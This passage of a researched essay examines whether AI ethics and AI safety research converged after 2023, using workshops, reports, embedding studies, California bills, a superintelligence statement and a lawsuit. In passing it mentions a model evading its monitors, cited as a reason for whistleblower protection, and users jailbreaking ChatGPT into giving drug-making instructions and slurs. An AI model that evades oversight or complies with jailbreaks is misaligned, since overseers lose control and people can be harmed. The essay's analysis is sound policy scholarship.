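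For example, a platform has 90 moderators, 30 for each of three languages, and each language community's welfare rises with the natural logarithm of its number of moderators. The platform then lets a program reassign them, but trains it on complaints in only two of the languages. The program keeps moving moderators out of the third. When only one is left there, the other two communities have 44.5 each, and their welfare has risen by ln(44.5/30), or about 0.39. The third community's welfare has fallen by ln(30), or about 3.4, which leaves it much worse off than if nothing had changed. Its loss grows without limit as its share of moderators approaches zero.

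Workshop participants questioned how well the argument describes real systems. The result may not follow if people's interests are connected. For example, moderators who remove a fraudulent advertisement in one language may also protect readers of other languages. Still, the argument gives safety researchers a reason, independent of any theory of justice, to worry about exclusion.

Other speakers approached inclusion from the ethics side. Google DeepMind researchers had asked focus groups of women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asian Americans to discuss a chatbot's answers, and the rules drawn from those discussions differed in important ways from developers' rules. Audience members asked whether a leading AI company could give such a process any democratic legitimacy. They also noticed that community advocacy groups were missing from most work on AI safety.

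The workshop seems to have gone well as a meeting, and participants criticised each other's work in detail. But most speakers presented projects they had already begun with their usual colleagues. The Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, reported that Lazar and others were planning further events to build up sociotechnical safety as a subfield. This counts as lasting collaboration only if participants from different fields later wrote something together, and nobody seems to have checked whether they did.

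### What happened in the institutions?

IASEAI still tends to put AI ethics and AI safety in separate tracks, but it let Roytburg and Miller present their evidence of the split at its 2026 conference. They addressed the association's members as a community at the intersection of the two fields.

The International AI Safety Report is better evidence of joint work. Governments agreed at Bletchley to support this assessment of research on advanced AI, and its contributors have included Nelson, Deborah Raji and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Raji contributed even though the report covers fears of losing control of AI, which she and her co-authors had called extremely premature in 2022. The civil society groups that reviewed the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) ranged from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation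 to the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

Roel Dobbe criticised the report in 2025 for being stuck in technical terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) then listed him as an informal reviewer, along with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the organisation behind the statement on extinction. It also listed Jess Whittlestone, Matthijs Maas and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote early bridging papers. Consulting a critic is a good sign, but writers can ignore a reviewer's comments, and being listed does not mean that a reviewer agrees with the report. Comparing drafts would show whether the ethics reviewers changed the text.

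The British government moved in the other direction. Its £100 million taskforce of 2023, which became the AI Safety Institute, relied on technical specialists from the start. In its first progress report, the taskforce called technical evaluations "critical" and promised to hire technical experts "at start-up speed". A blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute criticised the narrow range of knowledge this would bring in. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, gave it a remit concentrated on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

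Only a month earlier, the institute had helped provide the secretariat for the 2025 international report, a broad assessment by people from both fields. Its own work then lost part of that breadth. Ministers decided to narrow it, so the change is weak evidence about what safety researchers wanted. It does show that a definition of safety broad enough for both fields can be undone quickly when it depends on a government.

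### Are the papers becoming more alike?

If the divide had narrowed, the two literatures should have moved closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for this in the supplement to their study of the divide. A language model turned each title and abstract into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. They then measured how close the lists from the two fields were, using cosine similarity:

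similarity of *a* and *b* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The average similarity between safety and ethics papers rose over time, mostly because safety papers came closer to the average ethics paper. There was no matching shift in ethics papers towards the average safety paper. This could mean that safety researchers were taking up ethical questions, which was an aim of the sociotechnical programme.

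It could also mean that both fields had begun to study chatbots. If an ethics paper uses the word "loans" four times and "discrimination" three times, and a safety paper uses "robot" four times and "discrimination" not at all but "deception" three times, their similarity measured by word counts is zero. If "chatbot" replaced both "loans" and "robot", the similarity would be (4 × 4)/(5 × 5) = 0.64, although one paper would still be about discrimination and the other about deception. Embeddings are more sophisticated than word counts, but they also respond to a common subject.

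This may also explain the one-sidedness. The averages pool papers from all years. The ethics collection starts in 2018, while the safety collection includes older research on robots, game-playing agents and image classifiers. When both fields turned to language models, safety papers may have moved towards an ethics average based on relatively recent work, while the safety average still partly reflected the older research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves caution that researchers who write with AI tools may have started to sound alike.

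Conference programmes show a clearer exchange of topics. Work on jailbreaking and data poisoning, once typical of AI safety, now appears at ethics conferences. At AIES in 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi presented a philosophical account of what counts as an explanation in mechanistic interpretability, and Aslam and colleagues examined the ethics of machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. Both papers apply the humanities to a technical safety subject. But researchers can take up a topic from the other field without working with anyone in it, and nobody appears to have counted how many papers in 2025 and 2026 had authors from both fields.

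### Shared work or a shared word?

The divide may have narrowed after 2023 because researchers stopped treating present harms and advanced AI as separate subjects. The Google DeepMind framework, the international report and the new topics at AIES support this optimistic reading. A more sceptical reading is that safety researchers adopted the word "sociotechnical", which made their work sound broader, and carried on without ethics researchers. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* could fit either reading. It acknowledges past conflict between the groups and finds significant overlap in what they want, but it describes its proposals as extensions of AI safety, so ethics researchers would be joining a programme that others had named.

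Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh lean towards the sceptical reading. They suggest that calls for a sociotechnical approach may help explain why some safety papers discuss ethical concerns alongside safety concerns without deeply integrating the two. They also find the term unclear and did not include "sociotechnical AI safety" as a separate category in their study, so their counts cannot show whether papers under this label bridge the fields better than others.

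The evidence so far is consistent with a modest narrowing of the divide. A fairly small group, many of them at large companies or well-known universities, can now discuss both sets of risks in the same document. There is no sign that the typical safety or ethics paper has changed much.

Authorship would be a better test than vocabulary. Researchers could classify people by what they had published before July 2023, then count the later papers on sociotechnical safety with at least one author from each field. If the sceptics are right, such papers should be rare, and most papers should come from people who had already worked in AI safety.

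Repeating the 2023 survey of evaluations would also show whether a larger share now involves users or affected communities. If researchers still mostly test a model's answers to fixed questions in papers they call sociotechnical, they have adopted the term more than they have changed their methods.

The hardest test of sociotechnical safety research is whether it changes a company's decisions. If a company learns from a user study that people believe its model's errors far more often than a rival's, even though the model scores better on every factual benchmark, it could respond by delaying the release or changing the product. The study would then be part of its safety work. A company that instead publishes the benchmark scores and releases the model on schedule is still using the older, technical definition of safety, even if it calls its approach sociotechnical.

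## Have political campaigns achieved the cooperation that research did not?

A law can force a company to change its decisions, and people can campaign for a law together without agreeing on why they want it. Stix and Maas based their 2021 bridging proposal on this idea. Since 2024, campaigners have in effect tested it on two California bills, a dispute over state powers, a public statement and a lawsuit. Safety groups found many partners, but most were unions, privacy groups and parents' organisations rather than AI ethics researchers.

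### How an incompletely theorized agreement works

The term "incompletely theorized agreement" comes from constitutional law. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) described how people in a legal dispute can settle a case while disagreeing about fundamental principles, by agreeing on the result and a fairly narrow reason for it. If they can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

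Suppose a state is considering a law to protect employees who report dangers at AI companies. A safety researcher may want engineers to be able to warn that a model is evading its monitors. A union lawyer may think no employer should be able to fire someone for telling the truth. Both can support the law without discussing whether AI could cause human extinction.

Stix and Maas set two conditions for using such an agreement. The disagreement must be intractable for now, either because nobody can expect to resolve it soon or because people lack the time to argue it through. Both sides must also face an urgent practical problem. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a precedent. They also mention the technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists kept to concrete policy goals and helped prepare the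 way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems.

For AI, they suggested cooperating on four subjects: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, international rules on military AI, protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation, and limits on opaque systems that influence what people see and believe. An ethics researcher who worries about companies manipulating their customers today could support the same transparency rule for these opaque systems as a longtermist who fears that one generation could use them to impose its values on all later ones.

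Stix and Maas also warned that these agreements can be brittle. Because the partners haven't explored their differences, they may not know where their agreement ends until a new question divides them. They may also settle for a policy when further debate would have led both to prefer another. And if they agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", they lose the chance to debate their differences and still have no usable policy.

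### Two California bills

In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train to take precautions against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), lists three sponsors. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Another was Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. The third was Encode Justice, a youth group that began in 2020 by opposing the use of algorithms in bail decisions.

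By June 2024 the bill had 39 registered supporters. Many were safety organisations and small technology companies, but the service workers' union SEIU California and the Latino Community Foundation had also registered. Two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, would support the bill only if legislators amended it. The sponsors' final tally, quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, also included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and more than 180 artists.

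Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that they and several trade associations argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the development of models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called the bill well-meaning but warned that it would harm innovation, according to CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024). Opponents formed a broad alliance too, describing themselves as coming from across the ideological spectrum in a letter published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024).

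The best-known AI ethics organisations, including the AI Now Institute, Gebru's DAIR and Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, were on neither the June list of supporters nor the list of opponents. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, which is much like an argument from AI ethics. The bill would not have covered, for example, a small model that wrongly denied people welfare benefits.

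Newsom then asked Li and two other experts to lead a working group, and Wiener used some of its recommendations in a new bill, SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must include reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Developers choose their own standards and publish them |
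| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers may not release them | No ban on release |
| Independent audits | Required | Dropped |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first offence fell from $10 million to $1 million. Support grew, and the September 2025 list of supporters has 56 entries, including the Future of Life Institute, the children's media group Common Sense Media, TechEquity Action and the AI company Anthropic. The head of Omidyar Network, a funder on the ethics side, praised the bill's passage in a release from Senator Wiener's office. The reduced demands may have drawn some supporters, since Anthropic said it preferred disclosure rules to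 the previous year's technical mandates. But legislators made many of the cuts to satisfy opponents, and some supporters may have signed up before the last cuts.

The loss of audits mattered because outside testing is one of the few practices that people in both fields defend. People most concerned with present harms also gained little from the final text. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Michigan's 20,000 false fraud accusations would not have qualified, even if a covered model had made them. The whistleblower rules protect employees who work on critical safety risks. An employee who found that a model discriminated against Black customers would have to rely on California's general law, which protects people who report legal violations.

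The bill offered something to both sides. It included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. Of the 14 people who would design it, three would represent labour organisations, and three would come from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. Developers can also meet the bill's reporting requirement with a model card or system card, so state law now includes a format that ethics researchers invented. This is closer to a trade than to an incompletely theorized agreement, because each partner may be supporting a different part of the bill.

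### Did the same groups come back?

The two lists of supporters provide a rough test of whether the alliance lasted. Ten of the 39 organisations that fully supported SB 1047 in June 2024 were on the SB 53 list. They include the safety groups Redwood Research and Apart Research, as well as SEIU California and the progressive group Indivisible. Oakland Privacy moved from conditional to full support, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation was not on the second list. The iron workers, the state labour federation and the parents' group ParentsTogether all joined the SB 1047 campaign later in 2024 and also supported SB 53.

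Two of the three sponsors also returned, and a new safety organisation, the Secure AI Project, replaced the Center for AI Safety's political arm. A core of groups with different concerns therefore stayed together after a defeat, which most of the research workshops did not achieve. But AI Now, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League were missing from the second list too. The lasting partnership is between safety organisations and parts of the labour, privacy and child-protection movements.

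### Defending state laws

AI Now and the safety groups were more clearly on the same side in the fight over federal override. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amba Kak, who helps lead AI Now, testified to Congress against the ban. Encode also opposed it, as did unions, child-safety groups and state attorneys general from both parties. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill. Supporters failed to revive it in that year's defence bill, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

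Of all these campaigns, this one fits Stix and Maas's proposal best. The ban threatened rules on biased hiring tools as well as rules on catastrophic risk, so people in both fields had a reason to oppose it. The vote also set a deadline that left no time to settle their philosophical differences. And because they were defending the states' right to legislate, they didn't have to agree on which laws the states should pass.

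The limits of such agreements became clearer in October 2026, when Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would have overridden some state laws, and that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. The company had signaled this difference a year earlier, when it wrote in its letter supporting SB 53 that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones. Its allies could ignore this difference while they were all campaigning for a state law, but not once Congress was considering a federal one.

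### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. A short preamble listed several worries, including economic obsolescence, the loss of civil liberties, national security and human extinction, and people could sign because of any of them. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

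The signatories came from very different political backgrounds, but few of the prominent ones came from AI ethics. Gebru did not sign, although she and Torres had also concluded in their paper that nobody should try to build such machines. People can support a ban for different reasons, but they have to accept its description of what is being banned. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may worry that signing would make the idea seem more credible.

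The statement also has a weakness that Stix and Maas warned about. It doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough. No government appears to have adopted the ban, so the signatories have not yet had to answer these questions together.

### Do groups concerned with present harms now talk about extinction?

Some political campaigns have achieved cooperation between AI ethics and AI safety. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer organisation that had earlier campaigned against election deepfakes, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The plaintiffs rely on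 California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

This use of the argument is clever because the plaintiffs can hold the companies to their leaders' words without showing how likely extinction is. Critics had complained for years that such warnings were good publicity for the companies, but the warnings may now expose them to legal liability. The case is too new to show whether the argument will work in court or whether the plaintiffs will keep working together.

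Safety groups sometimes avoid mentioning extinction. In the part of its SB 1047 letter that the committee quoted, the Center for AI Safety's political arm wrote about the safety of Californians, national security, and a fairer chance for universities and start-ups. The committee's staff raised extinction themselves, quoting an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies listed it alongside entrenched inequality and misinformation.

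The change is much less visible among ethics researchers. Gebru still called claims of existential risk overblown in October 2026. The groups that have taken up the argument are mainly campaigning organisations. They need to persuade legislators, judges and the public, and can use whatever argument works with each.

### A common opponent?

Häggström wants the two fields to unite against the accelerationists, who fear regulation more than AI. His examples are Yann LeCun, the investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen. He considers AI ethics and AI safety natural allies because both want companies to take risks seriously and proceed carefully.

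He draws on an argument that the blogger Scott Alexander made two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Users had quickly gotten it to give instructions for making methamphetamine and to produce racist slurs. Alexander concluded that the leading companies could not control their AIs, and that until they could, neither people who wanted less racist AI nor people who feared being killed by AI would get what they wanted.

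This works well for chatbots that break their developers' rules, but less well when someone discriminates using a system that follows its instructions. Some advocates therefore propose basing an alliance on the view that a handful of companies are making decisions that affect everyone, with little oversight. Many people in AI ethics already believe this, and it would give the two sides a common reason as well as a common demand. But some people in AI safety are wary because members of a large coalition may stop saying what they think for fear of upsetting their allies.

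Torres rejects the alliance, puts safety advocates and accelerationists in the same camp, and predicts that both will race ahead once control seems solved. Torres also considers superintelligence an inherently Western and colonial project. Häggström used to find it absurd to group safety advocates with accelerationists. After reading Torres, he still disagreed but could see some evidence for it. Until recently, for instance, many safety advocates avoided calling for a slowdown because they didn't want to look like Luddites.

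The fight over SB 1047 is evidence against Torres's account of the present, because safety groups were campaigning for rules that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed. It can't refute Torres's prediction about what safety advocates would do if the problem of control were solved. But an ethics organisation can support an audit requirement with safety groups now without trusting them that far ahead, and oppose them later if they turn out to want something it considers wrong.

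Other descriptions of the factions make an alliance look less natural. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a forum post, divides people into doomers, realists and boosters, and observes that each pair shares a view that the third group disputes. Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks. Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a major worry now. Boosters and doomers agree that AI is advancing very quickly and that machines with general intelligence may be close. Which groups are allied depends on the question, and ethics and safety happen to be on the same side on regulation.

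Some writers divide the camps differently. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, replaces the accelerationists with "warriors", who talk about competition with China and often seek profit. The essay largely sides with the ethics researchers, but also argues that people who fear AI might kill everyone should still demand that it not profile and exploit anyone today. In Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, Ethan Zuckerman explains the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 as a clash between doomers and accelerationists, with no third side.

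By late 2026, some participants did not fit clearly into even a three-way division. Anthropic builds some of the most powerful models, supported SB 53 when much of its industry opposed it, circulated a bill that would have overridden some state laws, and is now a defendant in the Public Citizen suit. Campaigners may therefore agree with it on some issues and oppose it on others.

### Why a demand is easier to share than a research problem

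Signing a letter takes a few minutes, whereas a joint study can take two years. More importantly, every additional signatory makes a campaign stronger, whatever their reasons for signing. A legislator is more likely to listen to a union, a privacy group and an AI safety laboratory because the groups are so different. In a study, the same differences create extra work, because the co-authors must agree on what to measure and then satisfy reviewers who may respect only one of their methods.

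A campaign also doesn't force its members to rank their concerns. Both sides gain if the Senate removes a ban on state laws, but a research grant spent on one question isn't available for another. Campaigns have deadlines, and opponents who may win the vote if the two sides don't work together. Researchers face neither pressure, so they can postpone a disagreement indefinitely.

The postponed questions come back when officials have to apply a law. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. Some of the law's supporters may want it to cover smaller companies with dangerous models, while others may care more about models used to make decisions about jobs and benefits. To make a joint recommendation, they would have to discuss which harms the law is meant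 to address.
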